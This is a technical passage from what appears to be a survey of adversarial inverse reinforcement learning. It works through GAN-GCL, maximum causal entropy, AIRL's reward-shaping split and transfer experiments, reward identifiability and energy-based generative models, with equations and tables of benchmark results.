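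Liu and colleagues proved that the difficulty persists even with unlimited data. They studied a simple case in which the data and noise are Gaussians with a variance of 1 and means a distance R apart, and only the data's mean and normaliser are unknown. If the model starts out equal to the noise, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, and its minimum is roughly exp(−R²/8), which is about 0.000004 for R = 10. Nearly all of the decrease in loss comes before the estimated mean is accurate, and the loss is almost flat near the correct parameters. Gradient descent with standard step sizes therefore needs exponentially many steps as R grows, and so does Newton's method.

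Their first remedy is normalised gradient descent, which keeps the direction of each gradient but gives every step the same length. In the Gaussian case, this removes the exponential slowdown. They also replace the logarithmic loss with an exponential one, which extends the guarantee to a broader class of distributions. In experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, the two losses did about equally well with normalised steps and both beat ordinary gradient descent, so most of the practical gain seems to come from normalising the steps.

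The telescoping method divides the gap between the noise and the data into smaller ones. It creates intermediate datasets, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the estimated ratios. Two Gaussians ten standard deviations apart have a divergence of 50 nats, but with nine evenly spaced Gaussians between them, the divergence between neighbours is only half a nat. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related idea from diffusion models, averaging a ranking NCE loss over several noise levels. It presents this as a simpler alternative to designing better noise distributions.

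Training narrows the gap between the generator and the data, but the gap is widest at the start, and small differences at each step can add up to a large gap over a whole trajectory. The PR2 experiments had 100 time steps and seven torques per step. If the policy and the expert both choose torques from Gaussians with the same spread, and each average torque is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, the divergence is about 0.2 nats per step and about 22 nats over the whole trajectory. The telescoping paper found that classifiers fail at smaller divergences than this.

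## Unknown and random dynamics

The structured discriminator needs the density of a whole trajectory, which depends on the environment as well as the policy. For a policy π, the density is

$$q(\tau) = T(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad T(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the probability of each next state. The learner knows π, because it is the learner's own policy. It usually doesn't know P. Nobody has a formula for how almonds leave a tilted cup.

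### The transition probabilities cancel

The expert acts in the same environment, so the model of the expert should contain the same factor T(τ):

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,T(\tau)\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes out both densities and takes their ratio. T(τ) multiplies each of them and cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{D_\theta(\tau)}{1-D_\theta(\tau)} = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

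The learner therefore only has to evaluate its policy's action probabilities. In the pseudocode for GAN-GCL, the sum of their logarithms replaces log q(τ) in any environment, and nothing else changes. Z is now the sum of T(τ) exp(−c(τ)) over trajectories, but the dynamics term T(τ) also cancels from the importance weights, as in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The generator's loss simplifies in the same way:

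$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\Big[c_\theta(\tau) + \sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \log Z$$

Finn and colleagues deal with random dynamics in a footnote. Their formula for MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the past determines the next state. They add that a more general form exists but the analysis "largely remains the same", because the state probabilities don't depend on θ and so cancel in all likelihood ratios. This is correct for the equivalence, since the proof also works with T(τ) in both densities. But it doesn't settle whether the resulting model sensibly describes an expert in a random environment.

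### Maximum causal entropy

Leaving T(τ) out of the model would bias it toward actions with random outcomes. Suppose one action always leads to the same state and another leads to one of eight states at random, all at equal cost. Under exp(−c)/Z, the nine trajectories are equally likely, so the model predicts that the expert will choose the random action eight times out of nine. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra randomness from the environment "bonus entropy" and warns that it can produce policies that simply seek out unpredictable states.

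Gleave and Toyer show where the bonus comes from by splitting the entropy of a trajectory, for a fixed starting state, into the entropy of the state transitions and the entropy of the policy's choices. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximise only the entropy of the choices:

$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

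This is the causal entropy, in which each action's probability is conditional only on what the agent knows when it acts. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states, which can reveal the action. For example, if only the random action leads to a certain state, anyone who sees that state knows the agent took that action.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's average features gives a policy that one can compute backwards from the final step, where the future value V is zero:

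$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$$

Here s′ is the next state, Q is the value of an action, and V is a smoothed maximum of Q over the available actions. Ziebart and colleagues proved that when the dynamics are known and states appear one at a time, this policy has the lowest worst-case prediction loss of any policy that matches the features. Their 2008 method lacks this guarantee in random environments.

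Putting T(τ) into the trajectory model removes the entropy bonus. With equal costs, the model now expects each of the two actions half the time. But its recursion still differs from the causal one in how it values the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \log\mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcomes, even if they are unlikely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), an agent that uses this Q may take extremely risky actions if they have some chance of a high reward.

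With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to only one next state, so the two recursions are identical. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that causal-entropy and MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning are then the same energy-based model over trajectories.

For random dynamics, adding up log π along a trajectory of the causal-entropy policy shows what the footnote misses:

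$$\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = -c(\tau) - V(s_0) - \sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]\big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each step turned out than average. The transition probabilities no longer appear as factors, as predicted in the footnote, but they remain inside the expectations, which also depend on θ. The structured discriminator has only −c − log Z in place of this expression. The two match when the luck terms are zero and V(s₀) is the same for every trajectory, so V(s₀) can serve as log Z. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state when they derive the MaxEnt formula from the causal one. If only the starting state is random, a separate Z for each starting state would be enough.

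### The risky path

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example they simplified from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can take either a safe route to a goal through an intermediate state, for a return of 1, or a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time, also for a return of 1, and otherwise ends in a bad state with a return of −100.

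Without discounting, the trajectory model weights each outcome by its transition probability times the exponential of its return. The safe route gets e, the successful shortcut gets e/2, and the failed shortcut gets a negligible exp(−100)/2. Dividing by the total gives the third column of this table:

| Outcome | Return | Probability in the trajectory model | Probability under the causal-entropy policy |
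|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 2/3 | Almost 1 |
| Shortcut reaches the goal | 1 | 1/3 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Shortcut ends in the bad state | −100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

No policy can produce the third column, because shortcuts succeed only half the time. In the trajectory model, an agent can in effect get the good outcome by giving up log 2, or 0.69, units of return. Even for a one-in-a-million outcome, it would give up only 13.8 units.

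The causal recursion averages the returns before comparing the routes. The shortcut returns −49.5 on average and the safe route returns 1, so the policy takes the shortcut with probability exp(−50.5), about 10⁻²².

An agent that chose actions with the trajectory model's probabilities would take the shortcut a third of the time, end up in the bad state on one run in six, and get an average return of about −16. Gleave and Toyer make the stronger claim that the model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the safe route, but this requires a small discount factor, which reduces the value of the safe route's later reward. If each reward comes on arrival in a state, the discount factor has to be below about 0.31.

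### What adversarial training still learns

In GAN-GCL, this optimism affects the discriminator's model of the expert, and therefore the cost, but it doesn't affect the policy directly. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) shows that if the dynamics are fixed at their true values and only the policy can vary, fitting the trajectory model by variational inference becomes ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. GAN-GCL meets this condition because its policy runs in the real environment. For a given cost, the causal-entropy policy minimises the generator's loss, and in the example this policy almost never takes the shortcut.

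The adversarial game also still has an equilibrium at which the policy matches the expert. Write π_E for the expert's policy, and suppose it gives every action some probability. Set Z to 1 and let the cost be

$$c(\tau) = -\sum_t \log\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The model p_θ then equals the expert's distribution over trajectories, so no other cost can improve the discriminator. The generator's loss becomes the KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to the expert's, which is zero when π equals π_E. With this cost, V is zero in every state, so the trajectory model gives no extra probability to lucky outcomes and agrees with the causal model. These results hold even if the dynamics are random and the expert is not optimising anything.

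Imitation therefore still works with random dynamics, given a flexible enough cost and successful training, but it may not recover the expert's true cost. If the expert follows the causal-entropy policy for some true cost, then by the equation for log π above, the equilibrium cost equals the true cost plus V(s₀) plus the sum of the luck terms. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the equilibrium cost of a trajectory differs from its true cost only by a constant. With random dynamics, a lucky outcome gets an extra cost equal to the amount by which it beat the average.

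In the risky-path example, this exactly cancels the difference between the shortcut's two outcomes. Both outcomes have an equilibrium cost of 50.5, compared with almost zero for the safe route. When costs are written as rewards for reaching states, the learned solution gives 50.5 to the intermediate state on the safe route and the same reward to the goal and the bad state. This implies that the expert is cautious because it prefers the longer route.

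The error becomes visible if someone repairs the shortcut so that it always reaches the goal. Both routes then have a true return of 1, and the expert would take each route half the time. A policy trained on the learned cost would still take the shortcut only about once in 10²² runs.

Even if training starts from the true cost, the discriminator's gradient moves the learned cost away from it. Suppose the expert almost always takes the safe route and the current policy takes each route half the time. With Z at its optimal value, the discriminator outputs 0.57 for both the safe route and the successful shortcut, which have the same true cost. The gradient is 0.14 for the safe route's cost and −0.14 for the successful shortcut's. A descent step therefore raises the learned cost of the successful shortcut, although the expert values it as highly as the safe route.

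This matters more in more random environments. If the next state's value V has a Gaussian distribution, the trajectory model overvalues an action by half the variance of V. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 per step, or 0.5 over 100 steps, while a standard deviation of 3 adds 4.5 in a single step. The deterministic assumption is probably reasonable for a robot arm that repeats a movement almost exactly, but much less so for a car among other drivers.

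### Identifying the reward

Using the causal model removes the optimism but doesn't make the reward unique. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a closed formula for every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Without discounting, it is

$$r_t(s,a) = \log\pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]$$

where ν can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end of the episode. Each choice of ν gives a different reward, and ν is then that reward's value function V. The adversarial equilibrium corresponds to ν = 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π a "trivial estimator" because it fits the observed behaviour perfectly without being the true reward.

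*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces. When the dynamics and starting distribution are fixed, any number of demonstrations from the same environment still leaves exactly this freedom in choosing the reward, plus the freedom to change it arbitrarily where the optimal policy never goes.

Recent work therefore adds assumptions or different data. *Efficient Reward Identification* looks for a reward that is sparse or has low rank. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one of the possible rewards by least squares and bounds the error of estimating it from a finite sample, but the selected reward need not be the expert's. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards, even with random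 dynamics, if the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

The transition probabilities therefore matter again when the goal is to recover a reward and not just a policy, because separating an action's immediate reward from its future value requires the expected value of the next state. Rawat and Rust describe a method, GLADIUS, that trains a second network to estimate this expectation from observed transitions. It avoids modeling the dynamics but still needs an anchor action.

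Observing the same expert in a different environment gives more direct information about the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. For example, if an expert starts taking the shortcut half the time once it is repaired, they can't have been avoiding it because they preferred the longer road. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics and queries the expert under each choice. The method assumes that the reward is linear in its unknown parameters and that the expert is optimal, with entropy regularisation, under any dynamics the learner selects.

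## From whole trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues proposed a discriminator over whole trajectories in 2016 but did not test it. A year later, Fu and colleagues first tested the method, which they called GAN-GCL, and it did badly on three of four simulated tasks. Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the learned score and the policy's density in the discriminator but classifies single steps. It worked much better, though some of the theory no longer applies.

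### The first test of GAN-GCL

One task was to control a pendulum. In the other three, a simulated body had to move forward: a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Fu and colleagues first trained an expert on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They then hid the reward and gave every method 50 of the expert's trajectories. All the methods trained their policies with TRPO, on the same number of samples. The scores are true rewards averaged over five runs:

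| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

On a scale where the random policy is 0% and the expert is 100%, GAN-GCL reached 83% on Pendulum, 35% on Ant, 11% on Half-Cheetah and 1% on Swimmer. AIRL reached at least 82% on every task.

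Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also classifies single steps, but with an unrestricted discriminator. GAIL did about as well as AIRL, so the improvement over GAN-GCL probably comes from classifying single steps rather than from the structure of AIRL's discriminator.

Fu and colleagues blame high variance and overfitting. They write that a discriminator over trajectories "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal for the policy". This is plausible, since 50 demonstrations give a trajectory classifier only 50 real examples. If each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, a single-step classifier gets 50,000, though neighbouring steps are similar.

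Small differences also add up over a trajectory. Suppose the log-odds average 0.05 per step. For a single step, D is then about 0.51, and the classifier can still learn a lot. Over 1,000 steps the log-odds add up to 50, and D differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². Training then hardly changes the classifier's cost, even if that cost is poor.

The scores come from one implementation and can't show which of these problems caused the poor results. Guided cost learning had already learned from whole trajectories on a real robot, but the robot's movements lasted only 100 steps, and the method fitted a separate linear controller to each step and used regularisers designed for such tasks. The result is evidence that the 2016 construction does not work well with a general-purpose policy optimiser on long episodes.

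### A discriminator for single steps

Let f(s, a) be a learned score for one step, playing the part of a reward. The log-odds of the trajectory discriminator are then

$$\log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)} = \sum_t\big[f(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big] - \log Z$$

AIRL takes one term of this sum and uses it as the log-odds of a classifier for a single step. Solving for D gives

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

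The policy's reward for a step is again the discriminator's log-odds:

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Summing this over each episode and averaging over episodes gives the expected total of f plus the policy's causal entropy. The policy in GAN-GCL has the same objective, apart from the constant log Z. So only the discriminator changes, because it now has to classify each step without using the rest of the trajectory.

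Suppose training succeeds and the policy matches the expert's policy π_E. Real and generated steps then have the same distribution, so the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. That requires exp f to equal π, which by now equals π_E:

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

If the expert follows the causal-entropy policy for some reward, log π_E(a|s) equals the advantage function, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The advantage compares an action with the others available in the same state and doesn't measure how good the state is. If a state has only two actions and they are equally good, each has an advantage of log 0.5, or about −0.69, whether the agent is one step from the goal or a hundred.

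Subtracting V(s) normalises exp f. A trajectory discriminator needs only one normaliser, Z, for all trajectories. In the single-step version, exp f must sum to one over the actions in every state, so each state needs its own normaliser, whose logarithm is V(s).

### The state-frequency term

The structured discriminator is supposed to contain the generator's density, but π(a|s) is only part of the density of a step. The other part is how often the policy visits the state. Write d_E(s) and d_π(s) for the shares of time that the expert and the policy spend in state s. For a fixed policy, the best classifier of single steps has log-odds

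$$\log\frac{d_E(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)}{d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Setting this equal to AIRL's log-odds, f − log π, gives the best score:

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

The policy's action probabilities have cancelled, as in the 2016 construction, but its state frequencies have not. Take an action that the expert chooses half the time in some state:

| Expert's visits to the state, relative to the policy's | Best f |
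|---|---|
| Four times as many | 0.69 |
| Twice as many | 0 |
| Equally many | −0.69 |
| Half as many | −1.39 |

Only the third row gives the advantage. In the others, the optimum depends on the generator, which Finn and colleagues designed their discriminator to avoid. GAN-GCL doesn't have this problem because the transition probabilities cancel over a whole trajectory. For a single step, the state frequencies remain, and there is usually no formula for them.

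The extra term is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not distort comparisons between them. It does raise f in states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. This helps during training because it draws the policy towards those states, and the effect fades as the policy comes to visit them as often as the expert does. But a reward that depends on how often the current policy visits each state is hard to interpret as the expert's goal.

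Fu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the learned reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, so the final reward is hard to optimise from scratch. They attribute this to overfitting to the latest samples, but it can happen even with unlimited data because of the state-frequency term. To partly address the problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations, for both AIRL and GAN-GCL. In the earlier work on guided cost learning, the cost learned for pouring similarly worked for the policy trained alongside it but failed for a new one.

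### Where the derivation assumes a match

The paper's appendix aims to show that AIRL's discriminator follows the gradient of MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning, as the 2016 proof did for trajectories. Differentiating the loss produces a fraction with exp f in the numerator and the average of exp f and π(a|s) in the denominator. Fu and colleagues multiply both by the policy's state frequency, then treat the product in the numerator as the model's own distribution over states and actions. They justify this by assuming that the policy already maximises its objective, which would make the two equal. A later part of the appendix derives f = log π_E, also by assuming that the policy has already matched the expert.

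The first of these steps requires more than an optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer restate the result with the added condition that f must already be the advantage function of some reward. Under this condition, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient in an undiscounted, deterministic environment.

A one-step task shows why the condition matters. Suppose the expert picks the first of two actions 75% of the time, and f starts at zero for both. The best policy for this f picks each action half the time, so D is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, for both. The table shows how a training step changes f, before multiplying by the learning rate:

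| Update | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| AIRL, f = 0 for both actions | −0.083 | −0.25 |
| AIRL, f = −0.69 for both actions | 0.125 | −0.125 |

In the second row, the update lowers the score of the action that the expert prefers, because the values of exp f add up to 2 instead of 1 and most of the step corrects that total. In the third row they add up to 1, which makes f an advantage function, and the update is exactly half the likelihood update. With longer episodes, the correspondence holds only if the values of exp f add up to 1 in every state.

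Gleave and Toyer point out that f is not guaranteed to be an advantage function at any point during training. They think the theorem helps explain why AIRL often works but does not show that AIRL converges. They also note that people routinely apply AIRL with discounted rewards, where its discriminator no longer has the same objective as MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning.

Kang separates the two models more explicitly, calling AIRL's discriminator a "local surrogate" for the trajectory discriminator. Averaging the trajectory discriminator over everything except one step does not produce AIRL's discriminator, because a true classifier for one step would have to account for all the times and histories that could lead to that step. Kang argues that the surrogate is still justified because it gives the right policy objective and a gradient of the right form. The result f = log π_E then also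 requires that the policy visit states and actions as often as the expert does, and that the discriminator be flexible enough to represent the optimum.

Kang notes that even when both conditions hold, the advantage provides no new information. Anyone with enough demonstrations could estimate log π_E directly by predicting the expert's actions.

### Why an advantage transfers badly

Recovering a reward is useful mainly because it can be used to train a policy for a changed environment. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, since maximising it with an entropy bonus reproduces the expert's policy, but it may reward the wrong actions in a changed environment.

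Fu and colleagues give a small example. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent then has to return to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy is to choose a every time. Suppose instead that the reward comes one step earlier, so that the agent gets +1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b and 0 for returning. The best policy is the same, and demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. But if the destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the second reward still chooses a and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

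Moving payments along a trajectory in this way is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, replacing a reward r by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. What the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving. In the example, Φ is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B.

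Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping preserves the policy under *any* dynamics, including for an agent with an entropy bonus, as long as r′ depends on the next state. In the example, the agent would get its extra 1 for arriving at A, whichever action took it there. Shaping causes problems when a network learns the shaped reward as a function of s and a alone, because the network then stores the value of the state where the action used to lead.

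With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is a shaped reward of this kind:

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The potential Φ is the value function V. A network that learns A(s, a) has therefore absorbed the values of all the old destinations.

### Splitting the score into a reward and a shaping term

AIRL's remedy is to learn the two parts with separate functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

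Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a shaping term to discard after training. Since g depends only on the current state, it can't represent where an action leads. A state-only f without h would not work, because f has to equal log π_E, which differs between actions. GAN-GCL needs no such term because, over a whole trajectory without discounting, the shaping terms cancel except at the first and last states.

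Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and training reaches the exact equilibrium. The proof sets f equal to r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). It follows that if one state can lead to either of two others, the difference h − V must be the same at both. If chains of such pairs connect all states, h equals V plus some constant c, and g equals r plus (1 − γ)c.

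The requirement that the chains connect all states is called decomposability, and ordinary environments violate it. Gleave and Toyer's example is a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move takes the agent to an adjacent cell of the other colour, so no chain connects the two colours. Adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting γ from that of every black cell then leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. If a new environment also lets the agent stay where it is, it can collect the spurious 1 on every step by staying on a white cell.

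Allowing the agent to stay put *during training* would have removed the ambiguity, since every cell could then lead to both colours. Fu and colleagues state that the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated control tasks do.

Kang argues that each assumption is necessary. With random dynamics, for example, h(s′) depends on which next state the agent happens to reach, while the advantage does not, so f can't equal the advantage exactly.

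The assumption of an exact equilibrium matters because of the state-frequency term. Before the policy matches the expert, the best f contains the extra log(d_E/d_π), which depends only on the current state. The same comparison of the two sides then gives h = V as before, up to a constant, and

$$g(s) = r(s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)} + \text{const}$$

The extra term goes entirely into g, the part meant to transfer. A state that the expert visits four times as often as the policy does gets 1.39 too much reward. The shaping term does not correct this error, because it removes only errors caused by future values.

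### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the split on small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but it learned a shaped version of the reward when g could also depend on the action.

They then tested transfer on two control tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The wall makes it go around on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, the ant learns to run with four working legs, and the test version has its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Each method learned a reward in the training environment, and TRPO then trained a new policy on this fixed reward in the test environment. The scores are again averages over five runs:

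| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, moved unchanged | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | State and action | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL with a state-only reward succeeded. In the maze it did nearly as well as training on the true reward, while the other learned rewards favoured the point's old path, which the wall now blocked. The disabled ant learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration showed, but it scored only about 41% of what training on the true reward achieved.

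GAN-GCL's failures are weak evidence about whether costs learned from whole trajectories can transfer, because it had trouble learning a useful reward even in the original environments. Fu and colleagues suppose that it could learn a transferable reward in principle.

Two later papers repeated AIRL's part of the experiment. With a state-only reward, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 for the ant, and *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports −8.87 and 111.71. The maze result therefore looks reliable, and the ant result is consistently positive but well below the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues obtained with the true reward. The 2018 paper also tested a reward that depends on the action and reports −19.28 in the maze and 46.12 for the ant. These scores are clearly worse than those for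 the state-only reward but much better than Fu and colleagues found.

A state-only reward suits both tasks because they depend on where the body is or how it is moving. The restriction can lower performance on other tasks. In the imitation tests, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, less than half of the 1839.8 it scored without the restriction. One possible reason is that a function of the state can't penalise effort.

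Other researchers have since had poor results when transferring AIRL's rewards. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm is at fault, not AIRL. They replace decomposability with the condition that P minus the identity matrix has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition.

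The chessboard grid is a counterexample to their rank condition. If the policy tries every move, the grid satisfies the condition, but its reward remains ambiguous between the two colours. The proof is circular because it solves the equations by assuming that the error in the reward is zero, which is the result to be proved.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on this proof. Zhang and colleagues report better transfer from using proximal policy optimisation to train the policy while AIRL learns the reward, then soft actor-critic to train the new policy in the test environment. Proximal policy optimisation learns only from the current policy's samples, whereas soft actor-critic reuses old ones. Their result fits the finding by Orsini and colleagues that subtracting log π did harm mainly with soft actor-critic. Once the reward is fixed, there is no discriminator training for old samples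 to disrupt, so reusing them just saves time.

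## Adversarial training of energy-based and likelihood-based generative models

The 2016 paper also proposed using its construction outside reinforcement learning. A generator could replace Markov chains in training an energy-based model of images or other data. Adversarial training might also improve a generator whose density is computable, even though such a generator can be trained by maximum likelihood. Finn and colleagues tested neither idea. Others have since worked on both, though seldom with the structured discriminator.

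### The proposal for energy-based models

The algorithm carries over once a sample x replaces the trajectory and an energy E replaces the cost. The loss for the energy is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[E_\theta(x)] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{\frac12\tilde p(x)+\frac12 q(x)}\right]$$

where μ is again an equal mixture of real and generated samples and p̃ is an estimate of the data density. Finn and colleagues print both terms with the opposite sign. Gradient descent on the printed loss would raise the energy of real data and so make the data less probable. Their sigmoid has the same error, as mentioned earlier, and the correct discriminator is

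$$D_\theta(x) = \sigma\big(-E_\theta(x) - \log Z - \log q(x)\big)$$

Their generator loss, the average of E + log q over generated samples, has the right sign. Combining it with the sigmoid as printed would push the generator away from the data, because the discriminator would train E to be high on realistic samples while the generator was still minimising E.

An image generator can learn from its energy function more directly than a robot can learn from its cost. The robot's environment stands between its actions and their cost, and usually nobody can differentiate through it. A generated image goes straight into the energy network, so backpropagation shows how to change each pixel to lower the energy, and how to change the generator's weights to produce that change. For a normalising flow g with noise z, the generator's loss is, up to a constant,

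$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[E_\theta(g(z)) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|\right]$$

The second term rewards the flow for spreading its samples out. Only the discriminator's step runs the flow backwards, to compute the density of real images.

### Generators without a density

Kim and Bengio (2016) trained an energy function together with a generator in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, five months before the equivalence paper. Their generator was a network that turned uniform noise into an image x, so its density was unknown. Their energy function combined a learned part with a term proportional to the squared length of x. The squared term grows faster than the learned part, which keeps the partition function finite.

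Kim and Bengio update the energy function using a plain average over generated samples, without importance weights. If the generator does not yet match the distribution defined by the energy function, this update can make even a correct energy function wrong.

They also point out that the update resembles training a classifier. If D = σ(−E), the gradient of the classifier's average loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[(1-D)\nabla E] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[D\,\nabla E]$$

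When D is close to one half everywhere, this is a quarter of the difference between the two average gradients, so it points in the same direction as their update. The final results differ, because the output of a classifier without log q in its input approaches a constant as the generator improves.

In Kim and Bengio's method, the generator minimises the average energy of its samples minus its entropy, as in guided cost learning. The entropy term can keep the energy from becoming flat. Computing it exactly would require the generator's density, which is unavailable, so Kim and Bengio approximate it with a regulariser based on batch normalisation, a layer that standardises each unit's outputs across a batch.

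### Why entropy preserves the energy

*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why the entropy term matters. If the generator already matches the data but the discriminator scores some real samples better than others, training pushes the generator to produce more of the better-scoring samples, which moves it away from the data. The generator can stay in place only if all the scores are equal or if something else, such as the entropy term, counteracts that push.

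They add a convex function K of the generator's distribution to supply that push. The generator minimises, and the cost function c maximises,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[c(x)] + K(q)$$

At equilibrium q equals p, and moving a little probability from one sample to another must not lower the generator's loss. The sum of c(x) and the derivative of K with respect to q(x) must therefore be the same for every x that occurs in the data. This condition determines c up to a constant. For three samples with data probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with the constant chosen to make the first cost zero, the costs are:

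| Added term K | Form of the best cost | Costs of the three samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | 0, 0, 0 |
| Half the sum of q² | −p | 0, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Negative entropy | −log p | 0, 0.69, 1.79 |

Both added terms preserve the ranking of the samples, but only negative entropy gives the energy of a Boltzmann distribution. For samples that never occur in the data, the theory shows only that the cost may be higher by an unknown amount.

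The energy-based GAN that Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun proposed in 2016 has no such term. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and the energy is the reconstruction error. The discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[E(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\max(0,\,m-E(x))]$$

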